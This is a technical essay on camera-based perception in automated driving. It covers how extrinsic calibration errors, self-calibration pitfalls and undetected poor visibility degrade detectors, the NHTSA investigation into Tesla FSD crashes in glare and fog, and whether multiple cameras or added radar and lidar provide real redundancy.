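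This recall was large for its kind. Ford's 2020 recall for the same sort of misalignment, recorded in *Front facing camera improperly calibrated*, covered 24 Mustangs. Such recalls cover only defects that a maker traced to a batch of cars, not a camera that one garage refitted badly, so they can't be used to estimate how common misalignment is on the road.

### A misaligned camera can do more harm than a missing one

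*MIC-BEV* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a detector's performance drops when one camera's stored extrinsics are wrong. The cameras stood beside the road, not on cars. One test used simulated sites with up to four cameras, and the other used recordings from eight cameras along a real motorway. The scores below are a version of NDS that leaves out speed and attributes. The researchers had included blurred, missing and misaligned cameras in the detector's training.

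| State of one camera | Simulated sites | Real motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| Image removed | 0.789 | 0.717 |
| Off by up to 1° and 0.1 m | 0.828 | 0.699 |
| Off by 1–3° and 0.1–0.3 m | 0.777 | 0.693 |
| Off by 3–5° and 0.3–0.5 m | 0.737 | 0.692 |

At the simulated sites, a calibration error of more than about a degree degraded perception more than losing the camera's image completely. On the motorway, even the mildest error was worse than losing the image, because objects were up to 400 m away and a small angular error at that distance shifts their estimated positions a long way.

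The likely reason is that a misaligned camera adds clear features to the wrong grid cells, whereas a missing image adds nothing. MIC-BEV learns how much weight to give each camera, and it reduced the weight of a severely blurred one by 14%. But a misaligned camera still produces a sharp, normal-looking image. Its weight also depends on geometry that the software calculates from the stored extrinsics, which are wrong in this case.

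The figures don't transfer directly to cars. Roadside cameras often cover the same spot from several sides, so the remaining cameras can make up for a bad one, whereas most of the space around a nuScenes car is visible to only one camera. On the other hand, 3–5° is a large error for a camera bolted to a car.

### Correcting the error inside the detector

*NCGR* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on BEVFormer, whose grid cells read features from the wrong part of the image if the car cameras' extrinsics are wrong. NCGR predicts a small shift for each pair of cell and camera and moves the reading point before sampling the features. In training, the network processes the same images with correct and incorrect extrinsics and learns to make the grid from the incorrect extrinsics resemble the grid from the correct ones.

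Pan and colleagues tested it on nuScenes by altering the stored extrinsics of five of the six cameras. They gave each of the five a position error of up to 0.1 m along each axis and varied the maximum rotation error. The table gives NDS. CAPE is an earlier detector designed to depend less on exact extrinsics.

| Rotation error about each axis | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.520 |
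| Varying, up to 3° | 0.472 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Fixed at 3° | 0.418 | 0.457 | 0.436 |
| Varying, up to 15° | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.397 |
| Fixed at 15° | 0.241 | 0.287 | 0.337 |

NCGR has a clear lead at 15°, but a camera that far out of line has probably come loose. CAPE does better at 3°. Pan and colleagues didn't test errors between zero and 3°, the range in which factory tolerances and luggage matter. Fixed errors look worse than varying ones, but the fixed errors were always at the maximum and the varying ones were usually smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether persistence itself makes an error more harmful.

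The shift explains only part of the gain. When Pan and colleagues switched off the shift in the trained network, with five cameras misaligned by up to 15°, NDS fell from 0.397 to 0.343, still above BEVFormer's 0.280. More than half of the improvement over BEVFormer therefore seems to come from training on misaligned cameras. The most effective of the network's six correction steps reduced the average misplacement in the image only from 255 to 244 pixels. The design also caps the shift at 160 pixels, a tenth of the image's width, while a yaw error of 15° moves the centre of the image by about 306 pixels.

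NCGR improves detection, but it doesn't identify the misaligned camera either, so a garage couldn't use it to decide which camera to adjust. In one example, the front camera was correct and the other five were not, yet the network also shifted the front camera's reading points. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the shared grid. Where views overlap, a cell already contains features from the misaligned neighbour, and these affect how the software reads the correct image.

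### Self-calibration and the confident wrong correction

Online self-calibration estimates the extrinsics while the car is driving. A car with only cameras can, for example, use the lane lines, which on a straight, flat road converge at a point in the image that depends on the camera's pitch and yaw. It can also check whether two cameras with overlapping views place a lamp post at the same position. If the car has lidar, the software can also align the images with the lidar points. In *BEVCALIB*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) place features from a camera and a lidar in one bird's-eye-view grid, and a network outputs the correction that aligns them. They train it by adding known errors of up to 20° and 1.5 m to a correct calibration.

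Each clue can mislead. When the road ahead starts to descend, the lane lines converge lower in the image, as they would if the camera pointed too high. If the software adjusts its calibration to compensate, it will place pedestrians too far away on the next flat stretch. Unlike a single missed detection, this error affects every later image until something reverses it.

Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, examined how often corrections make calibration worse. They added artificial calibration errors to recorded drives with a front camera and lidar. Their basic solver searches for the camera pose that best aligns jumps in lidar distance, such as those at the outline of a parked car, with edges in the image. When the added errors were small, averaging 1.25°, the solver increased the average error to 6.24°. It also moved away from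 the correct pose when it started there.

In a diagnostic sample of small errors, the solver found a wrong pose that fitted better than the true one 93% of the time, so the problem was not a failure to find a good fit. Leaves, shadows and road texture create many image edges unrelated to distance, and some wrong poses happen to line up with them. When the starting error was large, combining 20 frames improved rotation by 2.5° but made the position worse by 18 cm, a correction that a check on rotation alone would have accepted.

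Confidence scores did not reliably separate helpful corrections from harmful ones. Ma and Yan calculated how often a helpful correction received a higher score than a harmful one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 75% over all cases but only 51% among those with small starting errors, because the score mostly reflected whether the starting error was large or small. Running the solver from several starting points and checking whether the answers agreed gave a better signal, but Ma and Yan found no threshold for it that would accept some corrections and still keep harmful ones acceptably rare.

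They then fed the corrections into software that estimates the car's own path. The path was off by an average of 7.5 m with the uncorrected calibration, 4.5 m with the true calibration, and 20.5 m with every correction applied. The software also measures the mismatch between its points and the images. This mismatch was slightly smaller with the harmful corrections (1.94 pixels) than with the true calibration (1.98 pixels), so an engineer monitoring it would have had no warning.

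The study used one camera, artificial errors and fairly simple solvers, so it doesn't show that self-calibration can't work. A learned solver did better on large errors. The case for separating the estimate from the decision to use it is stronger, and *CalibSwitch* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) does this with two networks. One proposes new extrinsics from camera and lidar data, and the other uses image quality and earlier proposals to decide whether to adopt them. In tests on nuScenes with simulated changes to the sensor positions, the system adopted 9.7% of proposals, and a detector that used both sensors scored 1.43 mAP points higher than it did with an update on every frame. But the proposals were off by 5.9° and 25 cm on average, so the system is better suited to recovering from a gross error than to correcting an error of half a degree.

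Timing errors can also look like calibration errors. A car turning at a junction may rotate by 30° per second, so a 50 ms error in an image's timestamp looks like a 1.5° yaw error in the camera's calibration. If the software adjusts the calibration to correct for this, the calibration will be wrong when the car drives straight. For this reason, Ma and Yan compensated for a gap of about 10 ms between lidar and camera. They also note that no fixed correction can repair wrongly paired images, since the displacement changes with speed.

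Even accurate self-calibration can hide a mechanical defect. ConsumerAffairs' *Automakers recall models to fix rearview camera problems* reports a Mercedes-Benz recall of cars whose driving camera might be poorly attached to the windscreen and could come off. Software that continually corrected for such a camera's changing angle would keep the scene model accurate until the camera fell. Limiting the total correction and recording how fast it grows would give earlier warning, which can go to the driver in a driver-assistance system but has to reach the operator's workshop in a driverless taxi.

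## Lost or degraded views, and whether the system notices

Calibration doesn't help if a camera's cable fails or the sun shines straight into its lens. The danger then depends largely on degradation detection, the system's ability to identify when its view has become too poor to rely on.

A dead camera is easy to notice because it sends no images. If it normally sends 20 a second, the system can detect the failure within a quarter of a second, after five missing images. A poor view is harder to notice because the camera keeps sending images on time and in the right format, even though glare, fog, dust or dirt hides part of the scene. If the software detects the problem, the car can slow down or alert a driver. Otherwise, the planner can't distinguish a pedestrian hidden by glare from an empty road.

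A car travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) needs about 83 m to stop, based on the braking values in the European Commission's 2022 regulation. Its front camera would normally detect a stationary vehicle ahead at 150 m.

- If the camera dies, the last image covered 150 m of road, so the car can stop within a stretch it has already checked, unless something has moved into it since.
- If low sun cuts the detection range to 40 m and the software recognises this, the car can slow to 74 km/h, from which it can stop within 40 m.
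- If the software doesn't recognise it, the car keeps going at 108 km/h, detects the vehicle at 40 m and hits it at about 81 km/h.

The dazzled camera still provides more information than the dead one, but a poor view that the system doesn't notice is the most dangerous of the three cases because nothing prompts the car to slow down. A supervising driver may not realise the danger either, because even a driver who can make out the stationary vehicle through the glare has no obvious reason to suspect that the software can't.

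### Switching cameras off

Most experiments on lost views remove images from a recorded dataset and measure how far the detector's score falls. This tests how well the software works with a dead camera, which is the easiest fault to notice.

Liu and Shen tested the loss of individual cameras on a car with two ordinary cameras side by side at the front and a 180° fisheye camera on each side. They compared BEVDet, which descends from Lift-Splat-Shoot, with versions of BEVFormer and PETR. Losing the front-left camera reduced BEVDet's mAP by only 3.7%, and the other two detectors lost more. With both front cameras off, PETR kept 61.1% of its mAP. Losing the left fisheye camera reduced the mAP of all three detectors by about half.

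The camera layout explains much of this. A neighbouring camera covers almost the same scene as the front-left camera, and the fisheyes cover part of the view ahead. Most of the left side is visible only to the left fisheye. If half the objects are on that side and the detector misses them all, the overall score falls by roughly half, even though detection on the right is as good as before. A car in that state might still be able to drive straight, but it shouldn't move into the left lane. A score for each direction would be far more useful to a safety engineer than the average.

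BEVDet's small loss is also less impressive because its mAP with all four cameras was only about 15%, compared with about 28% for PETR. PETR without either front camera still did about as well as BEVDet with all four.

On a car with the nuScenes layout, no camera has a close neighbour like that. If the front camera is lost, the cameras on either side still cover the edges of its view but leave 40° ahead uncovered. At 20 m, that gap is about 15 m wide, enough to contain the car's own lane and both neighbouring ones.

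### Losing all six cameras when there is also a lidar

Several recent papers report that detectors using both cameras and lidar keep working after losing every camera. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, introduce one method for this, Grace-BEV. They added it to detectors that merge camera and lidar features in one bird's-eye-view grid, including a version of BEVFusion, and tested them on nuScenes. The table gives the detectors' mAP.

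| Detector | All sensors | All six cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.3% | 0% | – |
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 56.2% | 0% |
| BEVFusion, trained with missing sensors | 56.1% | 44.1% | 12.1% |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3% | 63.6% | 32.8% |

With the cameras off, the score comes almost entirely from lidar, so the 63.6% doesn't show how a car without lidar would perform. The last column is more relevant to such cars. Ordinary BEVFusion scored zero without lidar, although all six cameras were working, because it had learned to depend so heavily on lidar that it couldn't use the images alone. A second sensor is therefore a backup only if the software has learned to work without the first. Even with Grace-BEV, the score without lidar was about the same as the 32.6% its camera-only part reached by itself.

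*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a stabiliser that corrects the merged camera and lidar features just before the final detection step. With all six cameras lost, it raised BEVFusion's mAP from 62.6% to 63.8%. When the cameras worked but the images were very dark, the gain was larger, from 58.8% to 63.2%.

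BEVFusion lost 6.6 points without cameras in these tests and 10.7 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Both groups used the same dataset, but each trained or ran its own copy of the detector. A difference of a point or two between methods from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Fog, sun and darkness

Zhang and colleagues also simulated bad weather at five severity levels by altering the nuScenes recordings. The table gives mAP for the mildest and harshest levels. On unaltered recordings, DETR3D scored 34.3% and BEVFusion 66.9%.

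| Simulated condition | DETR3D, mildest | DETR3D, harshest | BEVFusion, mildest | BEVFusion, harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 31.0% | 17.1% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| Sunlight | 32.1% | 18.7% | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| Rain | 29.8% | 14.9% | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Night | 21.5% | 2.0% | 63.7% | 62.1% |
| Snow | 11.4% | 0% | 59.4% | 0.5% |

In the harshest night condition, DETR3D detected almost as little as it would with all its cameras off. Every camera was still delivering images, so a check for missing images would not have caught the failure. BEVFusion's performance barely dropped at night because the simulation left the lidar data unchanged. BEVFusion also failed in the harshest snow, which affected both the cameras and the lidar.

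These figures depend on how researchers simulate the weather. Dong and colleagues also list low scores for DETR3D in snow and fog, but their score for sunlight is 41.6%, higher than the score Zhang and colleagues measured on unaltered images. Either the simulated sun barely affected the detector or one of the figures is wrong. In both cases, the sunlight score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in real low sun.

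Dong and colleagues also tested their stabiliser on 200 real frames from a car with one forward camera and a lidar. It raised BEVFusion's mAP from 24.1% to 29.2% at night and from 32.9% to 35.3% by day. This is better evidence than another simulation would be, though 200 frames is a very small test.

### Three remedies and their limits

One remedy is to remove sensors during training so that the network learns to work without them. For Grace-BEV, Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar data from a quarter of the training samples and the images from another quarter. The network scored 63.6% after losing all cameras, compared with 34.8% when the images were never removed in training. But simply removing data while training ordinary BEVFusion lowered its score by almost 11 points with all sensors working, and also lowered its score with the cameras lost. Grace-BEV avoided the drop by training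 its camera-only part first and then learning how to combine the sensors.

Developers of a camera-only car could remove one view at a time in the same way. The network might learn to keep a black image from disturbing the rest of the grid, and to make better use of the neighbouring cameras' images. But it couldn't learn to locate a cyclist who appears only in the missing view.

Another remedy is to reconstruct the missing information. Dong and colleagues' stabiliser estimates how reliable each grid cell is, then corrects the features in the weak cells. The detector stays unchanged, so a developer can add the stabiliser without retraining the whole system, and it lengthened BEVFusion's processing time by only 8%. A car without lidar would have to reconstruct a lost view from neighbouring views and earlier images. These can preserve a parked car that was in view half a second ago, but for anything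 that has arrived since, the network can only fill in what is usually there, which is mostly empty road. If the planner treats the reconstruction as an observation, the system can handle a lost view as if it were a good one.

Software can also weight each view by its quality. This works when another sensor covers the same space. Where only one camera covers an area, reducing its weight removes bad information without replacing it, so the planner has to treat the area as unobserved.

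Neither Grace-BEV nor the stabiliser measures how good the camera's view is, although both calculate something that resembles a measure of quality. Grace-BEV calculates a mixing weight from the lidar features alone, and Zhang and colleagues state that it isn't a calibrated estimate of the sensor's reliability. The stabiliser learns its reliability map from the share of lidar points that remain in each cell. When only the images were degraded in training, all the lidar points remained, so the stabiliser learned to rate those cells as fully reliable. Both methods can make detection more accurate in bad conditions without signalling that the car should slow down or alert anyone.

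### False alarms and late warnings

A degradation detector has to assess from the images themselves whether they are good enough. It might measure how many pixels are saturated, how much contrast remains, or how far ahead the software can still find lane markings, or it might be a network trained on examples of glare and fog. Either way, it produces a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which the system reacts.

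Engineers first have to decide what counts as degraded, because a saturated patch that is harmless in the sky can hide a pedestrian when it covers the road ahead. The important measure is how far away the car can still detect things, but the software can't measure this directly because it can't count the objects it has missed.

Suppose the detector checks the view once a second and wrongly flags one clear second in 1,000. That produces 3.6 false alarms per hour. If the view is bad in one second out of 2,000 and the detector catches 90% of those seconds, about two alarms in three are false. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A driverless car has to respond by slowing down or coming to a safe stop on its own, so each false alarm could leave it stationary in traffic.

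Waiting for three flags in a row removes many false alarms, but it delays the warning by 2 s, or 60 m at 108 km/h. A driver who needs 2.5 s to look up, understand the warning and brake travels another 75 m, and braking takes 75 m more. The warning therefore has to come at least 150 m, or 5 s, before a stationary vehicle. With the 2 s delay, the glare must start at least 210 m before the vehicle for the warning to come in time. Waiting also removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. Sunlight flickering through a row of trees, for example, may mislead the detector for several seconds.

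Regulators investigate needless reactions as well as missed hazards. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The same day, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions about cars that fail to recognise a poor view.

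### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The resulting investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system. The versions under investigation rely only on cameras to detect what is ahead.

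NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (PE24031), on 17 October 2024. It covered an estimated 2.4 million Teslas and began with four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) places it on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. A 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, and a Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed. Her family settled its lawsuit against Tesla on undisclosed terms, which leaves open what the software detected and when.

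NHTSA sent its first questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), and most of Tesla's answers are confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use its explanations of how FSD works in reduced visibility, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. Another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers a presentation to NHTSA on "Direct Photon Count". NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a further response has no public version. Later letters from Tesla (December 2025 and March 2026) refer to data requests about 22 and eight more reported incidents, but don't indicate how many involved poor visibility.

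Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software version data to remain confidential, but found that NHTSA had not justified withholding data on the operational design domain. Without the narratives and version data, independent researchers can't compare crashes before and after a software update.

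### Nine crashes and an update that might have affected three

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

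The suspected defect in Tesla's software was described in 2024 as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and by 2026 as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. A driver-assistance system needn't be able to drive through fog, provided it hands over to the driver in time, so the current question is whether Tesla's software detects when visibility is too poor for it to operate.

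In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An unnoticed poor view is dangerous because the system misses the hazard and gives the driver no reason to look for it.

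Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA. The company's own analysis concluded that the update, had the cars had it, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. The update probably wouldn't have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

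NHTSA opened the engineering analysis in a second document with the same date and title, extending the investigation to about 3.2 million cars and six more potentially related incidents. The agency is concerned about the detection system both in its original form and after the update.

Nine crashes are too few to show how often the system fails. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA later asked for the miles driven each month in each driving mode. Those figures would help to estimate an overall crash rate, but a rate for glare or fog would also require the miles driven in those conditions.

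The public documents don't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. There is a wider dispute about whether cameras alone can be enough, but the investigation has so far produced more evidence about missing warnings than about the value of another sensor.

### Tesla's photon-counting claim and the questions of July 2026

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a breakthrough "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Tesla has published too little for others to test this claim. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings rather than a finished image. That could help, because the processing that makes an image look good can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. But raw readings can't restore detail in saturated pixels, remove light scattered inside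 the lens, or recover light that fog or dust blocks before it reaches the camera.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked which hardware and software versions have photon counting, what tests Tesla ran in poor visibility, and whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash. It also asked for the system's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances could be used to calculate a safe speed for each condition, as in the example of the car with a 40 m detection range.

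NHTSA asks several questions about the trade-off between false alarms and late warnings. It wants the thresholds of two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and counts of their correct and incorrect decisions. It asks how long the system takes to recognise a poor view, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. It also asks about changes made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

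NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any studies of how the change affected safety. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it.

In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla for emails, test records and safety assessments related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA considers the document relevant to the design of the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document isn't public, and NHTSA's letter doesn't describe what Tesla found.

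NHTSA also asks Tesla to justify its public statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". But Tesla's owner's manual warns that sun, rain, snow and fog can significantly degrade performance. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already written to Tesla in 2025 about features and statements that might encourage drivers to rely too much on the system. Drivers who believe the posts may pay less attention, so a warning that gives an attentive driver just enough time may come too late for them.

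Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave it until 23 September to complete eight of the answers, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and needless braking. The engineering analysis was still open then, and NHTSA had not concluded that the cars had a safety defect.

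## Whether several cameras count as redundancy

If one of a car's eight cameras fails, the other seven can replace it only if they cover the same people and vehicles and are unaffected by the glare or fog that caused the failure. Engineers disagree about whether more cameras can provide enough backup or a car also needs radar or lidar.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform the same function, so that if one fails, another can still perform it. Diversity means that these ways differ, for example in their physical principle, software or training data. A channel is a chain of sensors and software that can trigger the car's response by itself. Two channels are independent if a failure in one doesn't change the probability of a failure in the other. Engineers use diversity to get closer to independence, but two very different sensors can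 still fail together.

Cameras that face different ways aren't redundant. If the left camera fails, the right one can't detect a cyclist on the left. The fields of view of the six cameras on the nuScenes cars add up to 460°, so even if all the cameras were at one point, each direction in 260° of the full circle would be visible to only one camera. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) therefore check, after each assumed fault, whether the car can still perform a function overall and whether it can do so in every direction that matters. A car without its left camera could pass the overall check and still be unfit to change lanes to the left.

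### What two overlapping cameras share

Two forward-facing cameras behind the same windscreen protect against a dead sensor or a stone chip in front of one lens. But low sun, fog or a film of dirt across the glass degrades both images. The cameras usually also share a computer and a neural network. If the training data contained nobody in a wheelchair, a second image from 20 cm to the side is unlikely to help the network recognise a wheelchair user. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also covers software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it.

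A second network helps less than it would if its errors were independent of the first network's. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how often small networks misread the same images, using a correlation that is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. Changing the structure of one network made no difference, and giving each its own training images reduced the correlation only to 0.58.

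In another test, five networks each received the same digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. These networks were less accurate, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and handwritten digits are very different from traffic scenes. Still, the result suggests that a second viewpoint may help more than a second network given the same image. The second viewpoint would help with a pedestrian who is hard to recognise from one angle, but not with fog.

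### Sensors that preserve different information

A forward-facing camera, lidar and radar are only partly redundant, because each captures only part of the information the car needs. In *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) make each sensor responsible for some of this information and ask how the sensors can together meet a safety requirement.

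| Information about the road ahead | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a vehicle | inferred | measured | measured |
| Speed of a vehicle | inferred from successive images | usually inferred from successive scans | measured |
| Brake lights and traffic-light colour | yes | no | no |

If a driverless car with all three sensor types loses its forward cameras at a junction, it can still avoid the vehicle in front, but it can't tell whether the light is red. That may be enough to stop safely, though not to finish the trip. Ferreira and Fallahi therefore make the required hardware depend on what the car has to do after a fault. If a car with only cameras loses its forward view, it loses every capability listed in the table for the area ahead.

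### Mobileye's two separate systems

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers, has promoted a design with two channels. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, set out the argument for it while working for Mobileye and Intel. Weast objects to merging all sensors into one model of the scene, because software designed to rely on every sensor may not cope without one of them. The alternative is a camera system and a separate radar-and-lidar system. The argument has four premises:

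1. Each system can drive the car safely by itself.
2. Each makes a dangerous perception error no more than once in 10,000 hours.
3. The errors of the two systems are independent.
4. The car stays safe as long as one system is right.

The chance that both fail in the same hour is then 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or once in 100 million hours. Weast's goal is once in 10 million hours. Proving the combined figure directly would take an impractical amount of driving, but a developer has to demonstrate only 10,000 hours for each system. Weast estimates that a fleet of 100 cars could do this in a few months.

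Other developers reason similarly. One interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described combining sensors and algorithms until "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian".

Tests can check the first two premises, but the result depends on which errors count as dangerous. Weast counts only errors that could make the car break a set of driving rules, such as keeping a safe distance, so a missed object 50 m off the road wouldn't count.

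The fourth premise needs a rule for when the two systems disagree. If either system can trigger the brakes, the car misses a hazard only when both systems miss it, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. Weast considers needless braking uncomfortable but not dangerous if other drivers keep their distance. Drivers often don't, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats false emergency braking as a hazard in its own right.

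That framework has separate camera, lidar and radar channels and brakes when at least two of them request it. If each channel independently misses 1 hazard in 1,000, the vote misses about 3 in a million. Two channels that can each brake alone would miss only 1 in a million, so the vote misses more hazards but causes fewer false alarms. According to the framework, BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, uses a slightly more complicated version. A channel that merges all the sensors normally drives the car, but the system switches to a safe fallback path if checks based on at least two individual sensors find a violation.

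### What happens if 1% of misses share a cause

The third premise, independence, carries most of the weight in the argument. Suppose each of two channels misses a fraction p of encounters, and a fraction β of those misses comes from causes that defeat both channels. The chance that both miss is about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If two cameras each miss 1 encounter in 1,000 and their misses share no causes, both miss the same encounter once in a million. If 1% of each camera's misses have a shared cause, shared causes alone add 10 joint misses per million encounters, and the total is about 11. The formula derived by Gottschalk and colleagues gives the same result with a correlation of 0.01.

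| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint misses per million, each channel misses 1 in 1,000 | Joint misses per million, each channel misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 11 | 1 |
| 10% | 101 | 10 |

Cutting each channel's miss rate tenfold would reduce joint misses a hundredfold if the channels were independent, but only about elevenfold if 1% of misses shared a cause.

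In Weast's example, if 1% of dangerous errors have a shared cause, both systems fail together about once in a million hours. That is 100 times less often than either system alone, but ten times more often than the goal of once in 10 million hours. To meet the goal, fewer than about one dangerous error in 1,000 may have a shared cause.

Such a low share is very hard to demonstrate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, so the argument loses its appeal, which was that it needed less data.

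In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, testers re-enact a partly blocked lane 1,000 times, and the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework's cautious formula, which adds one to the misses and two to the trials, gives miss rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. Even if the misses were independent, at least two channels would miss together about 11 times in a million, which is 22 times the rate that the example allows. The trials also provide almost no evidence about shared causes, because a channel with no misses can't have missed at the same time as another.

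Engineers can support the premise indirectly by training each channel on separate data and checking the tools the channels share. They can also measure miss rates separately for conditions that affect several sensors. For example, radar and lidar software sometimes fails to distinguish a stationary object from the background. Mobileye's design puts radar and lidar in the same channel, so this weakness makes that channel worse but doesn't make both channels fail together.

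### How often camera and lidar detectors miss the same object

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes validation scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each found. The last column below multiplies the two miss rates to give the share of objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

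| Distance from the car | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Within 10 m, the camera and lidar detectors missed the same object almost twice as often as independence would predict, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. But lidar found 72% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed. The camera detector found two thirds of lidar's misses and was especially useful for small objects. It alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

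These results come from research detectors tested on single moments, and a box in the wrong place counts as a miss. A production system gets many chances to detect a pedestrian as the car approaches, so its miss rate should be far lower. The correlation between its two sensors' misses could be higher or lower, because the few hazards still undetected after several seconds may be unusually hard for both. The labels also omit objects that no lidar or radar point hit, so the data exclude some objects that both detectors would have missed.

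Occlusion is one likely shared cause. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera and three lidar detectors, and all six did better on more visible pedestrians. Weather and light are others, though Cao and colleagues' data don't separate them. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) mention strong gusts of rain and low sun that blinds optical sensors, which include lidar. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected faults into driving software and found that strong light that overexposed the cameras and saturated the lidar significantly increased safety violations.

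Whether cameras and lidar fail independently depends on the conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, fog, rain, snow and sunlight degrade both sensors, and only darkness leaves the lidar data intact, so a lidar is a much better backup for a camera at night than in fog.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's switch to using only cameras is the best-known example of this approach, and the Cybercab extends it from driver assistance to a car with no driver. The case for using only cameras has four main premises.

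People drive mainly by sight, so visible light must carry enough information to drive. This is a good argument that some vision-based system could drive as well as a person, but not that a particular set of cameras and network can. Drivers can also shade their eyes, move their heads and slow down when they realise they can't see. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes calls into question whether Tesla's system can recognise when its view is poor. No experiment can settle what a future network might do, but testers can compare the distances at which attentive drivers and a current system detect the same pedestrian in the same glare.

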